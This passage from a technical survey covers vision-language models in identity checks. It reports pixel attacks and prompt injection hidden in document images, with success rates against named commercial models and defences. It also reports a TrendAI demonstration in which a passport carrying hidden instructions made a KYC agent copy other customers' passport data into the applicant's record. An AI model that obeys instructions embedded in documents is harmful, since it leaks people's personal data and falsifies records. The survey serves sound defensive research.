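Fifteen volunteers rated the text fully readable about 98% of the time on the attacked pages and 99% of the time on clean pages, so the errors had little to do with covered text.

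Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, a model that first finds the blocks of text on a page and then reads each one. Its text error, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.06 with an ordinary watermark to 0.84 under attack. In a smaller test, they gave the model the attacked pixels but the block positions from the clean page, and the error was only 0.07. The model could still read the characters, so the high error came from failing to locate the text blocks. ID card software that locates the card or its fields before reading them has a similar step, but Han and colleagues didn't test any such software.

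It is harder to make a model give an answer the attacker has chosen. In one example from *VisInject* (2026), an altered scan of a shipping bill was meant to make a small model, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, repeat a phrase about a card number. The model instead called the page a payment receipt and invented bank details, errors that would ruin a customer record.

The attacks are also much less effective when the attacker doesn't have the model that will read the page. Pages that Han and colleagues prepared against the larger InternVL model misled a smaller one from the same family in 50% of cases, compared with 12% for an ordinary watermark. Pages prepared against Qwen misled InternVL in only 12%, compared with 9%. A firm that fine-tunes a public model can keep its own version private, but these figures suggest that an attack prepared against a closely related model might still work.

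The evidence for this limit is stronger for commercial models. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) used open models to compute pixel changes to document images, then tested the altered images on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It tried three methods of getting a model to reveal private data or make an exact call to a software tool. Of the 18 combinations of method, goal and model, 16 never succeeded, and the best succeeded in 10% of cases. Two of the three methods never succeeded, even with no limit on how much they could change the image.

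Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacks failed because the target outputs were long. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens, and the attacker needs exactly one. Their result is good evidence against remote control of these models through pixels. It is weaker evidence that nobody could change a single digit, because a birth date is much shorter than a tool call. Newer models have also since replaced all three models.

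None of these experiments used photographs of printed pages. The closest test is one by Han and colleagues, who shrank the attacked pages. The attack's success rate fell from 98% to between 17% and 25% on Qwen, and from 72% to between 49% and 67% on InternVL. Preparing the attack for several sizes raised the rate on Qwen to between 23% and 41%. Photographing a page would probably damage a delicate pattern more than resizing does. An injection attack avoids the camera, but the service may still crop, rotate and compress the file. The threat that computed pixel changes pose to identity checks is plausible but has not yet been measured.

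### Text that a model follows as a command

An attacker can embed instructions in a document without access to the model's parameters. A VLM receives the operator's prompt and the document together and generates one output from both. Its design does not guarantee that it will treat the prompt as a command and the document only as material to copy. The model learns that distinction in training, as a tendency that an attacker can try to overcome.

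Early demonstrations made this look easier than it is. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in ordinary photographs, and GPT-4-turbo produced the attacker's chosen output in up to 64% of trials. But GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and the researchers gave it no other task to compete with the hidden instructions. An extraction model always has one, because the operator has asked it for a list of fields.

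In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of an instruction matters by giving six models two harmless instructions that contradicted each other, one typed and one inside an image. The models followed the typed one between 2 and 300 times as often, depending on the model. When the only instruction was in the image, they nearly always followed it, so they could read it.

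Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to do what users ask. Most of that training uses typed requests, and images appear mainly as things to describe. They compared models before and after this stage, and the results support their explanation. For Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the success rate of text attacks from 2% to 69%, but raised that of the same attacks in images only from 0% to 5%. When they trained three other models on harmless instructions in images, the success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. Models that learn to operate computer screens may lose some of their resistance to image attacks in the same way.

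In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues use this difference as a defence by converting untrusted text into an image before passing it to the model. They gathered every attack that two automated methods and seven human experts could find, and counted a case as broken if any of them worked. The defence cut the share of cases broken from 98% to 10% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83% to 31% on GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 98% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They state that it adds no protection when the document is already an image, as a photographed ID card is.

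### How OCR can give an instruction back its force

A VLM that reads a card directly may therefore already have some of this protection, but running OCR first and passing the text to a language model could remove it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested that step in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, using Qwen3-VL-8B and 89 ordinary documents. The model followed embedded instructions in 71% of cases when given the original text, 42% when given an OCR transcript of the page, and 1% when given the page image. Although recognition errors had damaged the instructions in the transcripts, the model followed them far more often than the intact ones in the image.

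The instructions in that test were to add a marker to the answer or change its format. Someone who wants a false customer record needs the model to replace the answer itself. Liu and colleagues separately tested instructions to do this on six models and 191 documents, using the same wording in text and in page images. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | Added a marker: text | Added a marker: image | Replaced the answer: text | Replaced the answer: image |
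|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% | 5.0% | 98.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 1.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 47.3% | 30.6% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

Qwen resisted the marker in images but not the replacement, and Gemini did the reverse. A buyer who tested only one kind of instruction could choose a model that follows the other kind. The replacement was a fixed phrase that nobody would mistake for a real answer, so the experiment doesn't show how these models would treat a believable date.

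Testing only one attack attempt also makes models look safer than they are. In a follow-up with 60 documents, Liu and colleagues let the attacker try up to eight different commands. The gap between how often Qwen added a marker with text and with images shrank from 37 percentage points to 3. GPT-5-nano still showed a clear gap however many commands the attacker tried.

Gemini resisted many embedded instructions that it could read. When asked to transcribe them, it copied more than 90% of the instructions to add a marker or use a new format, but it carried out only 38% of the marker instructions and 58% of the format instructions. This is reassuring for an extraction model, since it shows that a model can copy a suspicious line without following it. But Qwen and Gemini followed instructions in images much more often when the user gave permission.

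Liu and colleagues also traced the instruction inside Qwen by blocking the rest of the model from using the positions that held it. When the instruction was given as text, this stopped it from ever working. When it was in an image, its success in adding a marker fell only from 53% to 47%, because the image encoder had already spread the instruction to other parts of the page. Software meant to remove such text should therefore do so before the encoder processes the image. Cropping each field first, as some ID systems do, would remove text outside the fields but not an instruction inside one.

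If a model follows an instruction to replace a value, its verbalized confidence offers little protection, because the model generates it from the same document and prompt that produced the false value. Token probabilities might also be high, since copying a phrase from the page is easy. Liu and colleagues did not measure verbalized confidence or token probabilities.

### Defences on commercial models

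Chen and colleagues found that pixel changes mostly failed against the commercial models they tested, but visible instructions often worked. They took 100 document images, each paired with an ordinary question about its contents, and added a line of text to each image. A second model reworded that line after each failure, with up to 1,600 queries per image. The attacked model made the exact tool call the attacker wanted in 47% of cases for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and in 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the repeated rewording and the attack's library of earlier successes, the rates were 6%, 4% and 32%, respectively.

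Limiting repeated uploads to a bank would make such a search harder, but an attacker could still prepare the image elsewhere. The lines that Chen and colleagues refined against Claude triggered the tool call in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini.

A person would often notice these lines. When the text nearly matched its background, the attack's success rate dropped to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude but stayed at 77% on Gemini. Human review is therefore a partial defence, and how much it helps depends on the model.

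Chen and colleagues tested several automatic defences against the finished attacks and measured the share of cases in which the unwanted tool call still happened.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Telling the model to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Heavy image compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and scaling back up | 4% | 25% | 57% |
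| Adding a filtered transcript and a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Adding a full transcript marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. Blurring the image was the best defence for GPT-5.5 but worked poorly for Gemini. On an ID card, it would also damage the small print the model is supposed to read. The researchers prepared the attacks against undefended models, so an attacker who knew about a defence might well do better than these figures show.

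The last two rows don't necessarily contradict the finding that OCR makes instructions more dangerous, because the setups differ. In these defences, the model receives the transcript in addition to the image, and the attack was built for the image alone. Liu and colleagues replaced the image with the transcript. Their system prompt also told the model to treat the source as untrusted, so a warning by itself doesn't make a transcript safe.

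Services that accept PDF files can also check them for text that never appears on the rendered page but that software still extracts. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) describes a detector that examines the file's structure along with the extracted text. It reached an F1 score of 0.960 on 2,919 generated files, and in all 973 matched pairs it scored the file with the hidden instruction higher than the harmless one. The paper does not claim that the detector would be as reliable on real files. The method would not help with a photograph of a card, which has no such structure.

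### A passport that exposed other customers

The consequences are worse when the model is an agent, meaning that it can also use software tools, for example to search or update a database. At a security conference in March 2026, the security company TrendAI (2026) used a passport image containing hidden instructions to demonstrate an attack on a KYC agent.

In the set-up described in TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, OCR converted the passport image to text, and an agent running on Claude Code extracted the fields from that text and stored them. The agent never saw the image. It could read and write the whole customer database, while the applicant could see only their own record. The agent followed the hidden text and copied other customers' passport details into the applicant's record, and the confirmation page then displayed them.

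TrendAI generated 200 such instructions and tried each on 13 models, for 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had a model that leaked data, at least partly, in one or more runs. This shows that the attack is possible on many models, but TrendAI doesn't give a success rate. The company sells security products and built the vulnerable system itself. It says a real KYC service's exposure depends on the service's checks and on what its agent is allowed to do.

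The attacker wants to steal data, so the passport doesn't have to pass as genuine. If a service lets an agent act on a document before checking it, the agent could leak the records even if document authentication later rejects the passport. An employee who then compares the extracted fields with the image would also be too late to prevent the leak.

In the trade press article *KYC in the age of LLMs*, Bulatov uses the demonstration to argue that language models should never receive raw documents in identity checks. He recommends OCR because it is predictable and doesn't treat text as an instruction. Bulatov is chief technology officer of OCR Studio, which sells OCR software for ID scanning, so he has an interest in that conclusion. He also writes that the agent sent all stored personal data to an outside address, but TrendAI's report describes records appearing on the applicant's own confirmation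 page.

He is right that an ordinary OCR engine can't follow a command, but the demonstration already had an OCR step, and it passed the hidden text to the agent. OCR removes this risk only if no language model acts on its output, and it is still vulnerable to the pixel attacks that Song and Shmatikov described.

Bulatov also recommends keeping tools away from anything derived from a document, which doesn't require buying OCR software. This fits TrendAI's diagnosis that the main flaw was the gap between what the applicant could do and what the agent could do. If the extraction model can only return a fixed set of fields, and separate code writes them to that applicant's record, an instruction embedded in the document can't give access to other customers' data, though it could still make the model return a false birth date.

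## Asking vision-language models whether a document is genuine

An extraction model already has the picture of the card, so the easiest defence against forgery is to also ask it whether the document is genuine. The model would return the fields as before, along with its answer and a confidence score for that answer. Unlike extraction confidence, this score would at least be about whether the document is genuine.

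Most tests of this idea are zero-shot, meaning that researchers give a general model an image and a question without first training it on forgeries. The better models recognize many forgeries this way, but none is accurate enough to be a bank's only check for forgery.

### A test with 140 printed forgeries

In their survey, Das and colleagues asked vision-language models whether documents were genuine. They made 140 fake cards that imitated European and Indian documents, printed them on plastic and captured each with four devices, which produced 560 images of fakes. They added 136 images of genuine documents taken under matching conditions. Some of the genuine documents had the same design as the fakes, so a model could not do well just by rejecting unfamiliar layouts.

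Four of the nine models tested were general vision-language models. On 1 June 2026, the researchers used a fixed prompt to ask each one for a verdict and a confidence score. They combined the two into a single score for each image so they could also evaluate the models at stricter thresholds.

| Model | APCER at default threshold | BPCER at default threshold | EER | BPCER with APCER held at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
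| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 13.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.1% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 2.9% | 28.5% | 100.0% |

All four models did far better than guessing, and all had lower equal error rates than the five other detectors in the test. But GPT-5 accepted more than a third of the forgeries. GPT-5 Mini rejected no genuine documents at its default threshold, mostly because it tended to accept any document, genuine or forged. At a threshold strict enough to stop 99% of forgeries, it rejected nearly all genuine documents too.

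### What the error rates mean for 10,000 uploads

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 uploads, of which 100 are forged, and uses GPT-5 as its only check. At the default threshold, GPT-5 flags about 63 of the forgeries and passes about 37, and it also flags about 582 genuine documents. The other rows use the BPCERs that Das and colleagues measured at stricter settings.

| Setting | Forgeries accepted | Genuine documents flagged | Forged share of flagged documents |
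|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 37 | 582 | 9.8% |
| APCER of 10% | 10 | 2,621 | 3.3% |
| APCER of 5% | 5 | 3,203 | 2.9% |
| APCER of 1% | 1 | 7,746 | 1.3% |

The default setting could be useful for sorting. Employees would look at 645 documents instead of 10,000, and roughly one in ten would be a forgery. That only helps if they can recognize a forgery, and they would never see the 37 accepted forgeries. In the last row, the bank sends almost four fifths of its customers to review, and forgeries are hardly more common among the flagged documents than among all uploads. GPT-5 also doesn't meet NIST's limit of 10% for each error rate, since its BPCER was 26% when its APCER was 10%.

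These numbers are less precise than they look. Das and colleagues warn that four captures of one card are not independent, and their results suggest that a card's captures were usually all classified the same way. All nine default APCERs equal a whole number of cards out of 140, and all nine BPCERs equal a whole number out of 34, which is a quarter of the number of genuine images. If there were only 34 genuine documents, GPT-5's BPCER of 5.9% comes from two misclassified documents, and its 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 20%. The 582 genuine documents in the example could then be as few as 70 or as many as nearly 2,000.

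The forgeries were also all printed on plastic and shown to a camera, so a bank whose attackers upload edited files would see different rates.

### How confident the models were in forgeries

The same test gives each model's average confidence on genuine images and on attack images. These averages come close to showing how confident a model is when it accepts a forgery, but it is unclear what the attack column measures. It could be the average probability the model assigns to a forgery being genuine, or to it being an attack. Das and colleagues compare the two columns as if both measured the probability that an image is genuine.

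For the Gemini models, that reading is arithmetically impossible. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 30.7% of the forgeries, so the other 69.3% must have had a genuineness score of 0.5 or less. Even if every accepted forgery had scored 1, the average could not exceed

0.693 × 0.5 + 0.307 × 1 = 0.654

The column gives 0.696. It therefore most likely records the probability of an attack, with higher values being better.

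On that reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro was confidently wrong about the three in ten forgeries that it accepted. Its scores averaged 0.696, with a standard deviation of 0.450. The largest possible standard deviation for scores between 0 and 1 with that average is 0.460, which occurs only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. Gemini must therefore have been close to certain about almost every forgery. On the ones it accepted, its average confidence that the card was genuine must have been above 90%.

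This also explains the 100% in the first table. The forgeries that Gemini missed scored about as high as genuine cards, so any threshold that rejected them also rejected the genuine cards. GPT-5's scores were more spread out, with an average of 0.574 and a standard deviation of 0.284, so a stricter threshold helped somewhat.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini also have the same APCER, average and standard deviation on attack images. Two different models are unlikely to agree that closely, so one row may contain figures copied from the other. According to a footnote, Gemini 2.5 Flash's default threshold is its equal-error point, where APCER and BPCER should match, but they are 24.3% and 17.6%. These discrepancies don't affect the broad result, but they could affect a close ranking of the four models.

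### Later models

Newer models have replaced all four. *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several later ones on a related task. Each model had to say whether an image was AI-generated. The test used 600 AI-generated images that looked like notices, certificates, receipts, screenshots and similar material, plus 450 real images of the same kinds. It did not cover ID cards, and all the fakes came from one image generator.

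| Model | AI-generated images missed | Real images flagged | Missed among certificates, invoices and receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 9.6% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.5% | 2.4% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.3% | 0.4% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.7% | 2.2% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.5% | 4.0% | 10% |

Newer or generally stronger models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 missed more fakes than the much older GPT-4o, though it raised fewer false alarms. Results varied more between vendors than between generations, so a bank can't infer how well a model detects forgeries from its general reputation.

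The models also did worse when the fakes carried signs of having been photographed or passed around. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 82% of the images that looked like clean digital originals but only 39% of those that looked like photographs of a screen. GPT-5.4 caught none of the images that looked like screen photographs. One model judged a fake notice real, citing its layout, paper texture and consistent typography. Moiré from a screen is a reason for suspicion in an identity check, but a general model may take it as a sign that someone photographed or shared the picture in the ordinary way.

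### Edits that disappear when the image shrinks

A model has much less to detect when only the date on a card has been changed than when the whole document is invented. *Detecting Text Manipulation in Images using Vision Language Models* (Vidit, Korshunov and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of edit with FantasyID, the set of invented ID cards described earlier. The test used 786 unaltered images and 786 in which someone had digitally changed the text after capture, so it covered injection attacks.

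They report F1 scores for each class. Since the classes were the same size, those scores imply approximate error rates:

| Model | Edited cards accepted | Unedited cards rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, high resolution | 8% | 22% |
| GPT-4o, low resolution | 66% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 75% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 83% | 12% |

The first two rows show results for the same model and prompt at different image resolutions. In the low-resolution mode, OpenAI's service shrank each image until its longer side was 512 pixels. In the high-resolution mode, it allowed up to 768 pixels on the shorter side and 2,000 on the longer.

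A standard ID card is 85.6 mm wide. If it fills the picture, a character 2 mm wide covers about 12 pixels in the low-resolution mode and 28 in the high-resolution mode. Twelve pixels are enough to read a digit but too few to show much of the jagged edge where the new digit meets the old background, the flaw that Vidit and colleagues found in most of the edits. The model can therefore read an altered date correctly after the evidence of tampering has been lost.

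Resolution does not explain all of the models' errors, since Qwen received the images at their original size and still accepted three quarters of the edited cards as genuine. TruFor, a much smaller program that looks for breaks in a camera's noise pattern, beat Qwen and Llama on these cards when given large images, but it did not beat GPT-4o.

Two VLMs that other researchers had trained to detect manipulated images did no better. FakeShield performed at about chance level, and SIDA classified nearly every edited card as genuine. Their training data contained mostly altered scenes and objects and little altered text, and both models processed images in small patches at low resolution.

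### What a model can notice

When Vidit and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain a verdict on one edited card, it cited a name and a birth date that differed from the surrounding text in weight, alignment and sharpness. It also cited an expiry date (1977) that came before the birth date (1991). So a VLM can use both the look of the text and the consistency of the fields as evidence.

For the second kind, a model that understands text has an advantage over a detector that only examines pixels. Without special training, it can flag a card that expired before its holder was born. On an ID card, though, a few fixed rules about dates and formats cover most such contradictions, and ordinary code can apply those rules to the extracted fields more predictably and with less computation. A VLM adds more for contradictions that nobody thought to write a rule for.

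*DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading card with an altered table that looked flawless, so the forgery could be detected only by checking the arithmetic. The printed batting average was .381, but the player's 135 hits in 480 attempts gave .281. The card also had him turning professional five years after his birth.

VLMs have much more trouble detecting traces of tampering that have no meaning in words. A tampered region may have slightly different sensor noise from the rest of the photograph, or show signs of double compression. Training an image encoder to support descriptions and answers does little to make it preserve such details, since a caption for the picture is the same with or without them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeryVCR*, attribute part of the problem to models that reason about images mainly in text. They let the VLM call forensic tools,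 which turn hidden traces into images it can inspect.

In *Multimodal Models Meet Presentation Attack Detection on ID Documents*, Villanueva, Espin and Tapia (2026) found a particularly clear case of the same gap. They showed three small open models a fake card printed on plastic and asked for increasingly specific descriptions. Each model could earn up to three points for what it noticed about the text, security features, material and print quality.

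| Model | Text | Security features | Material | Print quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (3 billion parameters) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA 1.6 (7 billion) | 3 | 2 | 1 | wrong conclusion |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 3 | wrong conclusion | wrong conclusion | 0 |

All three models got full marks for the text and almost none for the card as a physical object, a failure Villanueva and colleagues call "physical blindness". The test used only one card and small models, but it is the closest anyone has come to observing a model read a forged document well and miss the forgery. Two of the three could also define a presentation attack and list its types, but they still did not recognize the example.

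### When the wording decides the verdict

Villanueva and colleagues then tested the same three models on 100 genuine images and 100 attacks, split evenly among paper prints, screens, plastic copies and physically tampered documents. The documents came from six countries in Latin America and Europe. Facephi, which sells identity verification, partly funded the work.

The 25 prompts are of seven types: short questions, single instructions with definitions, multi-step conversations, questions with examples, questions with background on fraud, assigned roles, and step-by-step recipes. Each cell below gives the APCER, then the BPCER, at the default threshold.

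| Prompt | PaliGemma 2 | LLaVA 1.6 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short question | 99% / 0% | 98% / 1% | 99% / 0% |
| Another short question | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 33% / 51% |
| Background on fraud | 0% / 97% | 100% / 0% | 7% / 89% |
| Step-by-step recipe | 100% / 0% | 0% / 99% | 0% / 100% |

The images were the same in every row. PaliGemma accepted nearly everything when the prompt was short and rejected nearly everything when it mentioned fraudsters. LLaVA and Qwen rejected all or nearly all the genuine documents when given detailed instructions. These results show a bias that changes direction with the prompt, although Villanueva and colleagues conclude that the models are systematically biased towards calling documents genuine.

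The models' scores contained some information that their yes-or-no answers did not. The researchers calculated each score from the probabilities of the answer tokens, so they could also change the threshold. With the best prompt for each model, the equal error rate was 25% for LLaVA, 26% for PaliGemma and 35% for Qwen. PaliGemma's scores with its best prompt ranked the images moderately well, but the default threshold was so badly placed that the model rejected every genuine document.

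A bank could set the threshold using its own labelled examples, but these equal error rates (EERs) are still too high for use. They also overstate the models' accuracy, because each is the best of more than 20 attempts on the same 200 images. Most prompts gave an EER between 35% and 55%, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. Attacks displayed on a screen were the easiest to detect, and colour copies on paper were the hardest.

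GPT-4o's answers also depended on the prompt's wording. When Vidit and colleagues used two shorter prompts on the FantasyID cards, it labelled every image as manipulated, which was reasonable because no country issues those cards. It could tell edited cards from unedited ones only after a longer prompt explained that the cards were artificial and told it to ignore printing flaws and look for text changed after the image was captured. The good result in the earlier table therefore depended on telling the model which kind of fake to look for, which a bank rarely knows in advance. A genuine card with a new design might also be as unfamiliar to a model as a fantasy card.

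None of these tests covered embedded instructions, which might be able to change the verdict as well as a field.

### Training a model for the task

Most of these failures come from models nobody had trained to examine documents. In *From Vision to Text*, Zeng, Tapia and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind DocShield, measured how much training helps. They fine-tuned SmolVLM2, a family of models with 500 million and 2.2 billion parameters, on genuine Chilean and Mexican ID cards. This is the small VLM mentioned earlier, which reached an EER of 0.93% on Chilean cards, while untrained models did little better than guessing. The EER on Mexican cards was 5.99%.

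Although the two tests used different images, GPT-5's 13.8% in Das and colleagues' test, achieved without training for this task, was much better than the untrained models' results in this study but worse than the small trained model's. The improvement from training did not carry over evenly to other documents. On synthetic documents, Zeng and colleagues recorded EERs of 9.66% for Portugal, 16.15% for Spain and 24.46% for Poland. They suspect the test material as much as the model, and argue that existing synthetic datasets may not reflect the problems of real cards. Either way, a bank that accepts documents from 50 countries can't assume that success on one country's card applies to the rest.

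DocShield, developed at Ant Group, is an attempt to train a model in the reasoning behind a verdict as well as the verdict itself. It is built on the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. The trained model first identifies the type of document and reads its text. It then looks for visual anomalies and for contradictions in the content, checks the two sets of clues against each other, marks the suspicious regions, and writes a report. During training, the model first imitated worked examples. It was then rewarded for a correct verdict, for marking the right number of regions in the right places, and, to a lesser extent, for its format and explanation.

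The main test used images from a new dataset of 5,397 document-like pictures, including signs, cards and other printed text.

| Model | Accuracy of verdict | F1 for forged images | Overlap with the altered region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before this training | 43.2% | 27.8% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7% | 83.2% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI model | 81.5% | 84.5% | 8.1% |
| DocShield | 91.4% | 93.2% | 32.4% |

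The last column shows that the general models often reached the right verdict without finding the altered text. A reviewer may then look at the region the model marked, see nothing wrong, and approve the document. DocShield located the altered text more accurately but was still far from exact.

The researchers also removed parts of the reasoning. Without the visual clues, the F1 score fell from 93.2% to 88.7%. Without the logical clues, it fell further, to 81.2%, so contradictions in the content were the more valuable evidence on these images. An ID card offers fewer contradictions than a receipt with totals or a table of statistics, so the relative value of the two kinds of clues might well be different for ID cards.

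DocShield handled damaged images fairly well. Heavy noise lowered its F1 score by 8.5 points, compared with 22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DocShield took about 35 seconds to process one high-resolution image on a single graphics card, which is slow for an applicant waiting on a phone.

The paper also reports results on T-SROIE, a set of altered receipts, where DocShield scored 99.4% and both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 99.9%. These scores are weak evidence of forgery detection because they are consistent with a test set that contains only forged images. A model that called every image forged would score 100% on such a set, so the scores do not show how many genuine receipts these models would reject.

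Ant Group's researchers report that DocShield fails in two situations. It flags harmless variation as tampering when images are blurred or cluttered, and it misses forgeries that are visually clean and internally consistent. The second failure matters more here, because a careful forger who uses a real person's details produces a card with no contradictions.

The only evidence left on such a card is faint physical and digital traces, which specialist detectors are still better at finding than vision-language models (VLMs). *From Sharp Eyes to Expert Mind* (2026) reports that VLM-based methods lag behind specialist models on subtle changes to text. A common workaround is to run a specialist detector separately and pass its result to the VLM. This can improve the combined verdict, but the VLM still depends on the detector to find the traces. The paper proposes training the specialist's knowledge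 into the VLM instead.

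## Specialised forgery detectors and the data they are tested on

Purpose-built forgery detectors mostly measure the traces that copying or editing leaves in the image, rather than reading the card's contents. Some catch nearly every forgery of one kind but can do no better than guessing when the editing method, the country or the camera changes. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what data it came from.

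### Traces of editing and recapture

A camera sensor adds faint noise to every photograph, and the phone's processing alters that noise. The resulting pattern runs through all of an untouched image, and a pasted or redrawn date usually breaks it. TruFor uses a neural network called Noiseprint++ to isolate this noise. As Korshunov and colleagues explain, it then combines the noise with the colour image to produce a map of suspicious pixels and an overall score.

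JPEG compression can also reveal an edit. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, splits an image into small blocks and rounds off fine detail in each. If someone edits a JPEG and saves it again, the original area has been rounded twice, while the inserted area may have been rounded only once, or in blocks that don't line up with those in the rest of the image. A detector called CAT-Net reads the rounded values as well as the visible picture.

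Other detectors respond to edges. A field cut from one image and pasted onto another can leave a boundary where sharpness, colour or brightness changes too abruptly. Blending softens that boundary, and the amount of blending strongly affects test results.

Printed or screen-displayed forgeries carry the printer dots and moiré described earlier. Both repeat at regular intervals, so they show up as conspicuous peaks in a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into repeating patterns. Das and colleagues describe a two-stage system in which one network picks out digital composites and another uses the Fourier transform to sort the remaining images into real, printed and screen-displayed documents. A related method measures the damage that scanning does to the guilloche, the web of fine curved lines behind the text on many documents.

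The route into the service determines which of these traces a detector can hope to find:

| Trace | Forged file injected directly | Forgery printed or displayed, then photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Break in the camera noise | May survive | The new photograph adds its own noise to the whole card |
| Uneven compression | May survive until the service recompresses the file | The new file compresses the whole card together |
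| Edge around the altered area | May survive, unless blending hides it | May survive in weaker form |
| Printer dots or moiré | Absent | Usually present |

A detector that looks for broken noise patterns may miss a forgery that has been printed well and then photographed. A wholly synthetic image is even harder to detect because it has no original area to compare with a suspicious one.

### High AUC and low F1 on the same pages

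*DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors, seven for photographs in general and seven for documents, on eight sets of altered documents and other images of text. The study ran each detector as published, without retraining, as a firm would if it had no labelled forgeries of its own.

These detectors score each pixel by how likely it is to have been altered. Pixel-AUC is the chance that a random altered pixel scores higher than a random unaltered one on the same page. Pixel-F1 measures how closely the pixels that score at least 0.5 match the altered ones. The last column below shows what Pixel-F1 would be if someone who knew which pixels were altered chose the best threshold for each image.

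| Detector and test images | Pixel-AUC | Pixel-F1 at 0.5 | Pixel-F1 at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFDN (documents), altered receipts | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.155 |
| TruFor (general), altered receipts | 0.978 | 0.664 | 0.697 |
| FFDN, FantasyID cards | 0.880 | 0.068 | 0.307 |
| TIFDM (documents), FantasyID cards | 0.879 | 0.300 | 0.348 |
| TruFor, FantasyID cards | 0.830 | 0.296 | 0.345 |

Zhao and colleagues summarize their results as a pixel-AUC of at least 0.76 with a pixel-F1 near zero. Many of their results fit that pattern, but not all. TruFor's AUC was only 0.66 and 0.74 on two of the datasets, and several detectors did worse. In other cases the F1 was respectable. But no detector met the researchers' modest standard for working reliably, which was an F1 of at least 0.3 on six of the eight datasets.

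Training on documents helped only when the test documents resembled the training ones. A detector trained on the DocTamper dataset scored 0.914 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.045 on the receipts. The best document detector and the best general one both averaged 0.34. Image size also affected the results. The detector IML-ViT reads only the top-left 1,024 by 1,024 pixels of a large image, and about 79% of the altered pixels on FantasyID cards lie outside that square.

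### Whether small edits explain the low scores

Most forgers change only a few characters. In the receipts with the smallest edits, the median altered area was 0.27% of the image, and in the dataset with the largest edits it was about 4%. In the photographs that researchers normally use to train and test forgery detectors, the altered area is 10 to 30%.

This difference alone can lower F1 considerably. Imagine a page of one million pixels, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are altered. A detector finds all 5,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is 9,950 pixels:

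F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) = 10,000 / (10,000 + 9,950) ≈ 0.50

If 200,000 pixels (20%) are altered and the detector is exactly as good, it raises 8,000 false alarms:

F1 = 400,000 / (400,000 + 8,000) ≈ 0.98

The detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases. Only the size of the edit has changed.

An F1 of 0.50 is still far from zero, so something else must go wrong too. The detector may also raise many false alarms. If it flags 20% of the unaltered pixels and finds 60% of the altered ones, F1 on the first page drops to about 0.03. Zhao and colleagues report rates of about this size for TruFor and similar detectors on documents. If false alarms are the cause, the remedy would be to raise the threshold above 0.5.

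They also give the opposite explanation, that scores on documents shift downwards until even altered pixels fall below 0.5. The detector then flags too little, and the remedy is a lower threshold. Where a new threshold helped, the best value was between 0.02 and 0.15, so those detectors' scores must have shifted downwards. The small altered area can't account for this, because a detector trained on photographs with large edits should, if anything, flag too much of a page with a tiny one.

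The two explanations probably apply to different detectors, although the paper presents them as one. A small edit does not always lead to a low score. On a dataset called MixTamper, where the median altered area is 0.45%, TruFor reached an F1 of 0.69. On FantasyID cards, where the altered area is about six times as large, FFDN scored 0.07.

### Setting a threshold on ten images

Zhao and colleagues conclude that firms mainly need to reset the threshold, and that ten images from the firms' own documents are enough to recover 39 to 55% of the gap between the default and the best possible F1. But in their detailed results, those percentages come from 200 images. With ten, the detector PSCC-Net's F1 rose from 0.104 to 0.255 on one dataset, which closes about 38% of the gap.

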